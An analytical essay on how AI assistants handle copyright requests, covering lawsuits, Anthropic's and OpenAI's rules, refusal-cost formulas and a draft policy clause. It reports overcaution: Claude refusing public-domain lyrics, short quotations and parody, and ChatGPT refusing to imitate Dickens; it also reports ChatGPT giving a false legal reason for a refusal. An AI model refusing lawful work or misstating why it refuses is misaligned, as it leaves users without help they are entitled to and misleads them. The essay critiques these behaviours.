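OpenAI lost a case over song lyrics in Germany on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in answer to simple requests. A regional court in Munich held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that storing them this way was itself copying. It found that giving them to users was a further infringement, and that OpenAI was responsible for the outputs, not the users, who had only asked for the lyrics. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

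If higher courts accept the Munich court's reasoning, refusing to recite lyrics would solve only part of OpenAI's problem in Germany, because users would no longer receive a copy but the model would still contain one.

### Lawsuits over characters

No American court has yet decided who is responsible when an image generator draws a protected character. The Hollywood studios suing Midjourney complain about ordinary requests as well as attempts to copy. Warner Bros. says that a request for a "classic comic book superhero battle" produced the studio's heroes, though the user had named none of them. A filter that checked only for names would have missed this request. Anthropic's instruction to consider the finished picture deals with the same problem.

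The studios also argue that Midjourney already blocks violence and nudity, so it could block their characters if it wanted to. This argument puts pressure on every company with working filters, because a company that gets better at refusing one kind of picture will find it harder to claim that it couldn't refuse another.

Chinese courts have ruled against AI services over Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a website responsible for generating Ultraman pictures for users, even though the site had bought the image generator from another company. The court awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, and ordered the site to make sure that ordinary requests no longer produced such pictures. It didn't order the site to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the site hadn't trained the model.

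In a case from Hangzhou, users uploaded pictures of Ultraman to a platform, trained small add-on models on them and shared the results. Although the platform had made none of the images itself, the court held it liable for helping its users to infringe, because it should have noticed such a famous character and could have acted. An appeals court upheld the ruling in December 2024.

The US Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion about responsibility for customers in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the March 2026 ruling that Midjourney now relies on. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing music illegally. The Court held that knowing about customers' copying isn't enough to make a provider liable. The provider must intend the copying, for example by encouraging it or offering a service designed for it.

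*Cox* helps an AI company less than it helps an internet provider, because a provider only carries files that its customers choose, while an image generator produces the picture. If a court decides that the company running the generator is the copier, the limits on secondary liability don't apply. But if the court treats the user as the copier, a published rule against drawing protected characters is useful evidence that the company didn't intend infringement.

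### The European code of practice

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. In its copyright chapter, they promise to use proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training material in an infringing way, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms of service. The European Commission's power to fine companies over general-purpose models was due to begin on 2 August 2026, a month before Anthropic's new prompt.

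The code doesn't ask companies to block everything that resembles a protected work. A parody or pastiche that EU law permits isn't infringing, and neither is a copy of a work whose protection has ended. A company could sign the code and still let its assistant draw a public-domain character or quote a line to mock it. It would need safeguards that can tell these uses from infringement, which cost more to build than a blanket ban.

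### The case for caution

A company that answers millions of people has good reasons to be stricter than a careful individual artist would be about one drawing of Pooh. If the company's model handles a type of request wrongly, it repeats the mistake for everyone who makes that request.

American law also makes some mistakes very expensive. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, without proof of the actual loss. For 20,000 songs, the maximum is

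20,000 × $150,000 = $3 billion.

A refused user can't sue, which affects the company's choice under the threshold formula from the first section. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a wrongly produced lyric costs a company $15 on average, after allowing for how rarely anyone sues, and a wrongful refusal costs it $1 in goodwill. The company does better by refusing whenever the chance that the lyric is protected exceeds 1/(1 + 15), or about 6%. At that threshold, it would refuse many lawful requests.

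Another reason for caution is that the assistant can't check a user's claim to own a song. People who want a protected lyric will say that it is old, or ask for it one line at a time. A rule that allowed exceptions for any plausible story would do little to protect lyrics. Refusing to give lyrics also does limited harm to users, since they can quickly find the words of most songs on websites that pay for them.

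This argument is strongest for complete modern lyrics. The music publishers' suits and the German ruling mostly concern exact or nearly exact copies, which compete directly with licensed ones. Few people need an assistant to recite all of a recent hit, and such requests rarely involve parody or criticism.

### The cost to lawful work

The case for caution is much weaker for short quotations. Critics and teachers need to quote, and American fair use often allows them to. A student who wants help with the last line of a modern poem can't get that line from Claude Fable 5.1, though Claude may discuss it if the student supplies it. None of these rulings or agreements requires a company to refuse a single line in a review.

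Parodists lose more, because Claude can't draw a protected character even to ridicule it, or keep the one line of a song that listeners need in order to know what the joke is about. A company might answer that it can't judge parody reliably, since even judges disagree about it. But in many requests the target of the joke is clear from the wording, and a flat ban treats those requests the same as the song about the cat.

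Claude's rule for refusals works badly for free works. When the user in Ohio asks for an invitation with Pooh in his red shirt, a helpful assistant could explain that the shirt is still protected and draw the bear from the 1926 book. But Anthropic tells Claude not to list the features it is leaving out, and not to use the real name in whatever it offers instead. If Claude follows this to the letter, the user gets an unrelated animal and never learns that a free Pooh exists. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to list the missing features because the list would show people how to put them back, but in Pooh's case the same list would also explain what everyone is free to use.

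## How should a rule for such requests be written?

Anthropic's cut-off of 1929 and OpenAI's sentence about respecting creators show two ways of writing a law. Lawyers call a requirement a rule if it settles the answer in advance, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and a standard if it leaves the answer to whoever judges the case, like a ban on driving at an excessive speed.

### When a rule is cheaper than a standard

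Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to research the answer before any case comes up. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, takes more work to apply, because each driver has to guess what a court would call excessive, and each court has to work it out. A rule is therefore better when the same situation comes up often, and a standard is better when cases are rare or very different from one another.

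In simplified form, let F be the extra cost of writing the rule and a the extra cost of applying the standard to one case. Over n cases, the rule is cheaper when

n > F / a.

Suppose a lawyer charges $2,000 to establish which features of the 1928 Mickey Mouse are in the public domain, and leaving the question to the model costs one cent more per request, in computing and mistakes, than using the lawyer's answer. With these made-up numbers, the research would pay for itself after 200,000 requests. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users could quickly receive that many requests about Mickey, but probably never about an obscure comic from 1934.

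Courts make a standard easier to apply over time, because their published decisions guide later judges. An assistant's answer to one user doesn't guide its answer to the next, unless a developer turns the first answer into an instruction or a training example. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) notes that current methods of training models on written principles largely lack an equivalent of the courts' duty to follow earlier rulings. An assistant that works only from a standard may therefore answer the same question about Mickey differently for different users.

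A rule works less well for parody. Many people ask for parodies, but they differ in their targets and in how much they borrow, so researching one helps little with the next. A company can say in advance which considerations matter, but the model has to weigh them for each parody.

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. "Before 1929" is a simple rule, while the full American copyright term, with its separate schedule for sound recordings and its lapsed renewals, is a complex one. A simple rule is easier to apply but forbids some things it should allow, or allows some it should forbid. Traffic law has to be simple because drivers can't consult twenty pages of exceptions at a junction. A model can process that much before every answer, so a company can give it a more detailed rule, provided the model applies it correctly.

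### What OpenAI and Anthropic argue

In March 2026, OpenAI argued for writing down much of how a model should behave. A model sees only the current conversation and rarely knows a user's full situation or what will happen to its answer, so even one that could work out the right behaviour with enough thought benefits from guidance prepared in advance. Such guidance also helps it treat similar requests more consistently. OpenAI argues that even a very intelligent model needs more than the instruction to be helpful and safe, because intelligence doesn't determine which values should take priority.

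Where a mechanical rule won't work, OpenAI uses decision rubrics, which are lists of considerations for the model to weigh. It adds a few examples, usually of a hard request near a boundary with one acceptable and one unacceptable response. The company compares this approach to a constitution and case law. A constitution can't cover every dispute in advance, so a legal system also needs rulings on particular ones.

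OpenAI has a useful test for drafting its own rules: a reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic request, and another reader should recognise that answer as "clearly inside or outside the lines". Its rule on creators fails this test for parody, because it leaves open whether the assistant may keep the opening line of the 2015 ballad.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles with a longer document, Claude's constitution, that explains why the company wants Claude to behave in certain ways. Anthropic argued that a model needs to understand the reasons to handle situations nobody foresaw, and that specific rules can work badly when followed too rigidly. It granted that fixed limits are more predictable, transparent and testable, and it kept a few for extreme dangers such as help with a biological attack. It also left room for separate guidelines on particular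 subjects.

The September prompt on lyrics could count as such a guideline, but it reads more like one of the fixed limits. It gives a cut-off of 1929 without a reason. If it explained that American copyright in older published works lasts 95 years, Claude could work out that a song from 1930 is free. But that reason would conflict with the cut-off, and Claude might follow the cut-off in one conversation and the reason in another. A company that gives a reason should therefore make sure the number agrees with it.

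### How models read a specification

Researchers have found gaps in specifications by giving the same difficult request to several models and looking for disagreement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three models write requests in which an assistant couldn't fully satisfy both. In some versions the user strongly favoured one of the values. For example, one user wanted a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing would halve costs, with no caveats.

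Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each of the two values. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever value divided the models more. In a set of more than 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement.

The better evidence about the text comes from five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the same Model Spec. Three judge models checked their answers against it. All five failed in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most, and in 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. If the text were clear and consistent, five very different answers should usually include an acceptable one. When none is acceptable, the text may contain two instructions that no answer can satisfy at once. The researchers found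 such conflicts, for instance between assuming that users mean well and withholding risky information.

But the five models may also have failed because of poor training, and in nine out of ten of the high-disagreement cases at least one of them passed. The judges weren't reliable either. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

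One of the judges' disagreements concerned text that a user supplied. The user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in modern slang with emojis, and the assistant refused. One judge approved, because the Model Spec lets an assistant push back against requests that aren't in the user's interest. Another objected, because it also tells the assistant to transform text that users provide. The same uncertainty could arise in copyright cases, such as when a songwriter pastes in a verse.

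In another case, the OpenAI models all refused to explain how to build a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and some offered nothing, but the judges passed all the answers. A copyright rule that only forbids copying likewise fails to separate helpful answers from unhelpful ones. An assistant could follow it by drawing the 1926 Pooh without his shirt or by refusing to draw a bear at all.

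A study by He and colleagues tested the wording of 56 rules adapted from an earlier version of Claude's constitution by asking five openly available models whether real chatbot answers complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Without further guidance, the models tended to read rules broadly. A model that reads "respect creators" broadly may apply it to old songs and general styles that nobody owns.

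The researchers then had one model read each of the five most disputed rules in twelve ways based on how judges interpret statutes, such as keeping to the literal words or following the purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of readings that reach each verdict. For a yes-or-no question, H is 0 if all twelve readings agree and 1 if they split evenly. A single dissenter gives about 0.41. A second model rewrote the rules to bring the average down, and the researchers tested the results on 5,000 new conversations.

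One of the five rules required an answer to "respect" everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights, among other things. Replacing "respect" with "not infringe upon" cut the average entropy from 0.345 to 0.096. The change probably helped because people can argue about whether an answer shows respect, while most answers plainly infringe nothing. It also made the rule less demanding. Seven people checked the rewritten rules for changes of meaning, and most found no substantial shift in the versions that He and colleagues selected. The researchers still warn that consistent judgements may not match what the rule's author intended.

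More detail in a rule usually makes models agree, but they may agree on the wrong answer. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) used 37,286 moderation decisions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. When the auditing model had the forum's full rules instead of only their headlines, the share of ambiguous decisions fell by 10.8 percentage points. Short descriptions accounted for 9.4 of those points, so the longer explanations added little.

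In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), several models sorted rules by whether an automatic checker could verify them. Giving the models a decision procedure, boundary rules and worked examples cut the share of disputed labels by 30.9 percentage points on the EU's AI Act and by 19.6 on American brokerage rules, but made no difference on rules for AI agents. Where the models agreed more, their answers moved further from the correct ones. A company that adds examples to a copyright rule therefore has to compare the model's answers with a lawyer's, because agreement between models doesn't show that they are right.

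Exceptions need careful drafting too. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) had eight models translate legal provisions into formal logic. One provision had an exception for police use of biometric data, and a condition earlier in the sentence required the data to be lawfully acquired. Four models applied that condition to the exception, and the other four exempted any law-enforcement use. The Claude prompt has a similar problem, because its exemption for public-domain works is far from the ban on drawing known characters.

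### A fixed year or a formula

Anthropic's cut-off of 1929 falls further behind US law every January, because the copyright term is "a moving wall", as CMOS Shop Talk's *What Do Chatbots Know?* (2023), from the blog of a well-known American style guide, puts it. Written as a cut-off for year N, the US term formula frees older works published before

N − 95.

| Year | Cut-off by the formula | Fixed cut-off | Years of free works withheld |
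|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1929 | 1929 | 0 |
| 2026 | 1931 | 1929 | 2 |
| 2027 | 1932 | 1929 | 3 |
| 2030 | 1935 | 1929 | 6 |

Anthropic might have chosen the older year on purpose, because models get dates wrong and sources often disagree by a year or two about when a song first appeared. With a cut-off of 1929, it wouldn't matter if Claude thought a song from 1931 dated from 1929.

But a company that wanted a safety margin would probably want the same margin every year, while this one grows each January. The prompt also separately tells Claude to decline when it is unsure of a date. A two-year margin does little for users abroad, where Ira Gershwin's lyrics, for example, may stay protected for decades longer. It seems more likely that somebody copied a cut-off that was correct in 2024, though Anthropic hasn't explained its choice.

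A company that wants a two-year margin can write "before the current year minus 97", which gives 1929 in 2026 and 1930 in 2027. Willison found that Claude's prompt includes the current date a few lines from the end, so Claude has the information it needs for the subtraction. Ordinary software could also calculate the cutoff year and insert it into the prompt, to avoid relying on the model's arithmetic.

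The formula will become wrong if Congress changes the copyright term again. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) explains that when a contract mentions an industry standard without a date, it is usually assumed to include later revisions. A copyright rule could likewise refer to "the current US term" and give the formula as this year's way of calculating it. Somebody at the company would still have to watch for a new law, because a model can't follow one it hasn't learned about.

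### A draft clause

The draft below is an illustration, not any company's policy, and a lawyer would want to change it.

> This rule applies when a user asks you to copy or adapt an existing work or character, but not when you discuss or summarise a work or imitate a general style.

The second sentence is there because models tend to apply rules broadly. Without it, a model might refuse to write a poem with bouncing rhymes because Dr. Seuss used them too. The default comes next.

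> Help, unless your answer would copy protected material and no legal exception covers the use.

"Copy" is easier to judge than "respect", for the same reason that "infringe" was easier to judge in the experiment by He and colleagues. The clause then states the facts that can change the answer.

> Consider which version the user wants, how and where they will use it, and today's date. In the United States, a book, song, picture or film is free if it was published more than 95 years before the current year. Use only features that first appeared in free works. A parody may borrow what people need to recognise its target, if it comments on that target. Do not design a brand for goods around a character that another company already uses as a brand.

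This passage combines rules and a standard. A company can research the date and the features in advance, but the model has to judge how much a parody needs to borrow. Each exception has its own sentence and condition, so a model can't also apply the parody condition to free works. The formula covers the written song but not a recording of it, which needs separate dates.

Two examples can mark the boundary. An American user asks for the words of a song published 96 calendar years ago, and the assistant provides them. Another asks for the words of a song published 95 calendar years ago, and the assistant summarises the song and says when it will become free. The examples give the song's age because a named year would go out of date, as "1929" did.

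The next part deals with users' claims.

> Believe what users tell you about themselves and their plans, unless the conversation contradicts it. Check what they tell you about a work. If a user claims to own a work that you recognise as someone else's, you may edit the text they supply, but do not supply more of the work.

This is a compromise between OpenAI's trust in users and Anthropic's refusal to take their word. A professional songwriter can get help with a verse from a song already on the radio, but nobody can get the remaining verses by falsely claiming to have written it. A liar could still get a pasted lyric translated. The clause allows this risk because the user already has the words and nobody can prove authorship in a chat. A user with a first edition can also correct a wrong date if the assistant can check the evidence.

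> If the answer depends on the country and you do not know it, ask where the user will publish. Otherwise, do not ask.

The second sentence spares people a pointless question about *Hamlet*. The clause also has to say how sure the model must be.

> An assistant should be at least 90% sure that a copy is lawful before reproducing a whole lyric, a whole poem or a long passage. In other cases, the use only needs to be more likely lawful than not.

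Both thresholds come from the refusal formula in the first section. The stricter one assumes that wrongly providing a complete lyric does nine times as much harm as wrongly refusing one, and the other assumes that the two mistakes do equal harm. These ratios are guesses, and a company with better evidence about harm should change them. A model's estimate of its own certainty may also be inaccurate, so developers would have to compare it with how often the model is right.

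> If you are less sure than that, offer the nearest version that meets the limit. Say what you left out and why.

This closes the gap in the gun example, because an assistant could no longer comply by simply refusing when a lawful alternative exists. It is also the opposite of Anthropic's instruction not to describe missing features. Some users will learn from the explanation how to put the red shirt back on Pooh, but most people already know about the shirt.

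The last part covers operators, the businesses that build services on the model.

> An operator may tell you the country, the intended use and any licences it holds. It may make this rule stricter, but it may not allow copying that needs a licence it does not claim to have.

A card company with a licence from Disney could then let its customers order cards showing Winnie-the-Pooh in his red shirt. Even without a licence, a company could tell the assistant that its customers are in Britain, so that the assistant wouldn't need to ask them.

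### Six cases

All six requests below date from December 2026. The fourth column compares the draft's answer with the legal position that the earlier sections described.

| Request | Facts | Answer under the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of "I Got Rhythm" | User in Ohio; song from 1930 | Provide them | Right |
| Party invitation with Pooh in a red shirt | User in Ohio | Draw the 1926 bear; explain that the shirt may be protected | Right |
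| Tintin as he looked in 1929 | Country unknown | Ask where the user will publish | Right |
| Reply to the 2015 ballad, keeping its opening line | The reply mocks the ballad | Write it | Probably right |
| Betty Boop logo for a new handbag range | Fleischer Studios uses her as a brand | Decline the logo; offer an original one | Right |
| Next sentence of a recent novel, requested 200 times | The user says each is for a review | Provide each sentence | Wrong |

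In the last case, the user gets most of a chapter. Quoting a single sentence in a review is more likely lawful than not, so every request passes the lower threshold. The stricter threshold never applies, because no single answer contains a long passage. Under the draft, the assistant should also believe the user about the review, at least until the requests become absurd.

Anthropic's prompt prevents this extraction by forbidding even short quotations and requiring Claude to keep declining once it has refused. A narrower version would stop the extraction but still let reviewers quote.

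> Count everything you have copied from the work during this conversation, not only what the latest request asks for. After you decline, change your answer if the user offers a correction that you can check, but not if they only reword the request.

Two hundred consecutive sentences now count as a long passage, so the assistant stops well before the end of the chapter. If it declines a request for a 1925 poem because it misdated it to 1935, the user can still show that the date is wrong.

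A revision can also create new mistakes. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a useful way to look for them, in which a model writes short scenarios that comply with one version of a policy but violate another. For example, a teacher might spend an hour writing a worksheet and ask for thirty short quotations from different parts of a novel, each with a question about it. The first draft allowed this, but the revision would not, because the quotations add up to a long passage, even though nobody could read them in place of the book.

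The wording therefore needs another change.

> Count passages together if they would give the reader a continuous part of the work. Count short quotations from different places separately if each serves its own comment or question.

The teacher gets the worksheet, but the user who wants the chapter still can't get it. That user could ask for each page in a new conversation, and a model that can't see the earlier conversations would restart its count each time. Rewording the rule won't fix this, so the company would need a separate check that compares requests across conversations.

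## What can an assistant do between full help and refusal?

Under the draft clause in the previous section, an assistant should offer the nearest version it may lawfully produce. The clause doesn't specify how near that version should be, or when the assistant should offer nothing.

### Six replies to one request

In December 2026, the user in Ohio wants a party invitation with Pooh in his red shirt. An assistant could reply in any of these ways, listed roughly from most help to least.

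| Response | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Full help | "Here's your invitation, with Pooh in his red shirt." |
| Help with a short note | "Here's your invitation. The red shirt may still be protected, so please don't sell copies." |
| The free version | "Here's Pooh as he looked in the 1926 book. I left out the red shirt because it may still be protected." |
| An original alternative | "I can't draw Pooh in his shirt, so here's a badger called Bramble having a picnic." |
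| Description or analysis | "I can't draw him, but I can describe the 1926 bear if you'd like to draw him yourself." |
| Refusal | "I can't help with this picture." |

A short note is useful when the risk lies in what the user does later. For example, anyone in the United States is free to draw the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse, but someone who plans to print him on shirts should know about Disney's trademarks. If the picture itself is an unlawful copy, adding a note doesn't make it lawful. OpenAI takes the same view of other forbidden material. In one of its examples, an assistant still breaks the rule when it disowns a terrorist group's views but writes the group's recruiting pamphlet.

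An assistant can leave out the forbidden part of a request and help with the rest when the two can be separated. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn that excludes white people. In the approved reply, the assistant explains that it can't include the exclusion and writes the rest of the advertisement, so the user gets something usable and knows what is missing.

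When a user asks Claude to copy the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, Anthropic's prompt has it offer either to draw an original picture-book cover in bold, hand-painted colours or to discuss the composition, palette and lettering of the real one. The new cover is more useful to a parent planning a party, but a design student might well prefer the discussion.

### Choosing by expected cost

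The formula in the first section compared only full help and refusal. To add a safer variant, such as the 1926 bear, let p be the probability that the picture the user asked for would infringe. Suppose that wrong compliance costs 4 and refusing a lawful request costs 1. If the request was lawful, the variant costs 0.3, because the user gets most of what they wanted but not all. If it was unlawful, the variant costs 0.4, a tenth of the cost of wrong compliance, because something protected may have slipped into it. The expected costs are

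- full help: 4p
- safer variant: 0.3(1 − p) + 0.4p
- refusal: 1 − p

Full help and the variant have the same expected loss when 4p = 0.3 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.3/3.9, or about 0.08. The variant and refusal have the same expected loss when 0.3 + 0.1p = 1 − p, which gives p = 0.7/1.1, or about 0.64. The assistant should therefore help in full when p is below 0.08, offer the variant when p is between 0.08 and 0.64, and refuse when p is higher.

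Without a variant, the assistant would switch from full help to refusal at p = 0.2. With one, it would be a little more cautious about full help and much less ready to refuse. The two thresholds in the draft clause are based on there being no variant, so a company should lower them where a good one exists.

It is unclear whether Pooh's red shirt is still protected, so we can set p, the probability that it is, at 0.5. The expected loss is then 2 for full help, 0.5 for refusal and 0.35 for drawing the 1926 bear without the shirt. From January 2028, when the shirt is certainly free, p falls close to zero and the assistant should draw the shirt.

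All these costs are illustrative, and the bands move a good deal when they change. Write W for the cost of wrong compliance and R for the cost of refusing a lawful request, as before. Let v be the cost of the variant when the request was lawful, and k the share of W that the variant still carries when it was not. Then full help is best below

v / (v + (1 − k)W)

and refusal is best above

(R − v) / (R − v + kW).

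| Change to the assumptions | Full help below | Refusal above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Wrong compliance costs 15 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Wrong compliance costs 1 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Variant costs 0.8 when the request was lawful | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Variant carries half the infringement cost | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Variant carries no infringement cost | 0.07 | Never |

A loss of 15 fits the earlier example of a company worried about lawsuits over lyrics. A variant with a loss of 0.8 is nearly useless, like an invitation that doesn't match the user's Disney paper plates.

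The formulas also show when a variant is worth offering at all. It is the best choice for some value of p only if

v/R + k < 1.

A variant can be the best choice only if the share of usefulness it loses plus the share of risk it keeps is less than one. A picture that is half as useful and half as risky as the one requested is therefore never the best choice, whatever the damages for infringement.

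The calculation does not count the disappointment of a user whose request was unlawful. It also depends on the value of p, and a model that gets a song's date wrong will use the wrong value.

### Correcting only the wrong responses

Research on refusal calibration (adjusting how readily a model refuses) also uses a pair of thresholds. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a checker to a finished model without retraining it. After the model drafts a response, the checker gives the user's request a refusal score, using fixed rules for clear cases and a simple classifier applied to the model's internal representation of the request for the rest.

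If the model answers a high-scoring request, the checker replaces the answer with a refusal. If the model refuses a low-scoring request, the checker has it try again. When the evidence is weak, the checker keeps the first response.

The researchers wanted to avoid damaging responses that were already right. In their tests, an earlier method that adjusted the model's internal activity without looking at its first response turned a correct refusal to plan a casino robbery into step-by-step instructions, and a helpful answer to "How do I blow up a balloon?" into a refusal. Keywords can't settle whether a request is dangerous, since "blow up" also appears in harmless ones. With the checker, three models refused more reliably and kept most of their general usefulness.

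Only part of this carries over to copyright. Chang and colleagues assume that every request has one correct treatment, either an answer or a refusal, so their middle band contains no safer variant. Their classifier also screens for harmful intent. Requests for the words of a 1930 song and a 1931 song show the same intent, but in 2026 only the first song is in the public domain in the United States, so a copyright checker would have to look up the work.

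It would still help to inspect the first response before changing it. If a model has correctly drawn the 1926 version of Winnie-the-Pooh, a filter that reacts to the word "Pooh" shouldn't replace the drawing with an apology. The researchers also found that a checker can impose a refusal by pasting in a fixed sentence, but can repair a needless refusal only if the model writes a good answer on its second attempt.

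### The blue hedgehog

In an example from Claude's September prompt, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog running very fast, and adds that their son "loves that little guy". Claude replies that the character is Sonic, so it can't put him on the banner. Instead, it draws a skateboarding axolotl, a kind of salamander, racing across the words "HAPPY BIRTHDAY". Anthropic says it wants "an unrelated original design rather than a disguised variant".

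Willison sent Claude the same request the day after the date on the prompt and got the same axolotl, described in nearly the same words. He judged the picture "not very good." Claude offered to add the boy's name or age, or to change the colours to suit the party. In that trial, at least, Claude followed the example closely and didn't ask what else the boy liked.

Claude has good legal reasons to offer an unrelated design. Sonic first appeared in 1991, so he is protected in the United States until the end of 2086. As with the Batmobile, changing his colour or costume would make little legal difference, and a model asked for a "similar" hedgehog may include more of Sonic than anyone requested. A near copy also invites requests that bring it gradually closer to the original. The parent asks for longer spines, then for red shoes, and no single request looks like the one Claude should have refused.

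The decision model leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that p is 0.9 and that a near copy carries a loss of 0.3 if the request was lawful and 2, half the full infringement loss, if it wasn't. Its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9, or 1.83. Suppose the axolotl carries a loss of 0.9 if the request was lawful, because it gives the parent little of what they wanted, and no loss if it wasn't. Its expected loss is 0.09, compared with 0.10 for a refusal.

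That narrow margin also supports the main objection, which is that an axolotl is hardly more use to this parent than a refusal. The boy loves Sonic, and one banner on a kitchen wall does almost no harm to Sonic's owner, Sega, so someone might argue that Claude should just draw Sonic. With p at 0.9, however, drawing Sonic is better than refusing only if an infringing banner does less than a ninth of the harm of a needless refusal. That may be true for a single family, but a company whose model draws Sonic for every family that asks also has to consider the risk that Sega will sue.

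Claude could give the parent more help without copying Sonic. It could draw an ordinary brown hedgehog on four legs overtaking a snail in a party hat, because copyright doesn't protect the idea of a fast hedgehog. It could also design a racetrack banner with the boy's name on it and leave space for a shop-bought Sonic sticker. Neither picture would reproduce Sonic, so the rule probably allows both, though a model that copies the example's axolotl won't produce either.

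The argument for an unrelated design is much weaker when a free version of the character exists. An artist who draws the 1926 Pooh takes everything from a free book, so the result isn't a disguised copy of Disney's bear even if it reminds people of him. Sonic, by contrast, has no free version. One possible rule is for the assistant to use the free version if there is one and an unrelated design only if there isn't.

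For written work, ChatGPT now offers a compromise that stays closer to the request. *Copyright win* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that in July 2026 ChatGPT stopped writing "in the style of" famous authors, living or dead. *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a request for an opening scene in the style of Stephen King. ChatGPT declines to imitate his "exact style" but offers an original scene built on "small-town dread", so a reader who wanted a frightening story still gets one.

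But the law didn't require even that much distance. Keverenge also asked for the opening of the *Odyssey* in King's style, and ChatGPT refused. Homer's poem is in the public domain and copyright doesn't protect King's style, so ChatGPT could have written the passage without using protected material, as long as it didn't copy a modern translation or King's own sentences.

### When to ask a question

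"Draw Pooh for a card" could mean at least two different bears. Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, calls a request like this underdetermined, because the facts in it are compatible with more than one answer. The paper conjectures that no reply to such a request can do all of the following:

- give a definite answer;
- say only what follows from the facts supplied;
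- avoid favouring one option without a reason.

In the paper's example, one student has higher grades and another has greater financial need, and the user asks who should receive a scholarship. If the model names either student, its answer depends on its own ranking of grades and need. Refusing to choose leaves the question unanswered but keeps the model neutral, so Venugopal concludes that not every refusal is a failure.

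The argument depends mostly on its definitions, since it defines strict neutrality in a way that rules out any choice the user's facts don't support. The paper also reports no experiments. Its practical advice is more useful. A model should answer directly if only one answer fits, and ask if the user has supplied no criterion. It should give conditional answers if several criteria are plausible, and recommend something with its assumptions stated if the user needs a decision.

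These conditions overlap. The teacher who wants the 1929 Tintin on a school magazine has named no country, and several countries are plausible, so the advice supports both a question and a conditional answer. Costs can help to choose between them. Let p be 0.4, the share of users in the earlier example who would publish in the EU, and suppose that a question costs everyone 0.1 in effort. A safer variant, such as an original boy reporter, costs 0.34. Asking costs

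0.1 + 4 × 0.4 × f,

where f is the share of the EU users who falsely say that they will publish in America. Asking is better than the variant as long as f is below 0.15. The assistant can't check anyone's answer, so a company would have to guess f. It is probably low for teachers and higher for people who already know which answer gets them the picture.

The passage on illicit behaviour in OpenAI's October 2025 text bars the assistant from asking questions only to decide whether to refuse. When a user's purpose is unclear, OpenAI wants the assistant to assume good intentions and usually help.

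There is also a practical argument for the ban. A question of this kind stops only honest people, and everyone else learns from it what to say next time. Asking which bear the user wants doesn't have this weakness, because the user gets a picture either way.

An assistant can often help and state the conditions that apply instead of asking about the user's country or purpose. If a teacher asks for a drawing of the 1929 Tintin, the assistant can draw it and add, "You can print this in the United States, but in Belgium it needs a licence until 2054." The teacher learns about the restriction without having to explain anything. But a publisher in Brussels would get the drawing too, so this approach suits small, low-risk uses. Asking first makes more sense when the user wants a whole range of merchandise.

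An assistant can also help first and ask afterward. Anthropic tells Claude to try to address even an ambiguous request before it asks for clarification. For the invitation in Ohio, that would mean drawing the 1926 bear and asking whether that version works. Users who are happy with the drawing don't need to reply.

### Giving the true reason

In July 2026, ChatGPT declined to write a mystery in the style of Agatha Christie because her "works are still under copyright", according to The Next Web (2026). The reply presents a company's choice as a legal requirement, since copyright wouldn't prohibit an imitation that takes none of her text, plots or characters.

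The statement about her works is also only partly true in the United States. *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, published in 1926, has been free of copyright there since 2022. In Britain all her novels stay protected until the end of 2046, because she died in 1976.

The Next Web takes the reply as a sign that OpenAI moved its limit from living authors to any author still in copyright. In an audit published on 15 July, ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones. However, The Next Web also says that by 27 July ChatGPT was avoiding requests to imitate Charles Dickens, who died in 1870 and whose novels are out of copyright everywhere. So copyright may not have been the limit. If a model is meant to decline a request but has no information about why, it may generate a plausible reason.

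A false reason for refusing can do more damage than the refusal itself. Suppose an amateur theatre company in Ohio asks for help with a play based on *Roger Ackroyd*. If the assistant merely declines, the company can still write the play itself. If the assistant also wrongly says that the novel is protected, the company may give up the play or pay for a licence it doesn't need.

An honest assistant says whether the law or the company's policy limits its help. For the Christie request, ChatGPT could say, "OpenAI's policy is not to imitate a named author closely, though copyright doesn't protect style." If a user in Ohio asks Claude Fable 5.1 for the words of "I Got Rhythm", it could say, "This song is free in the United States, but my instructions don't allow me to reproduce lyrics from 1929 or later." Anthropic's rule on lyrics neither requires nor forbids this explanation.

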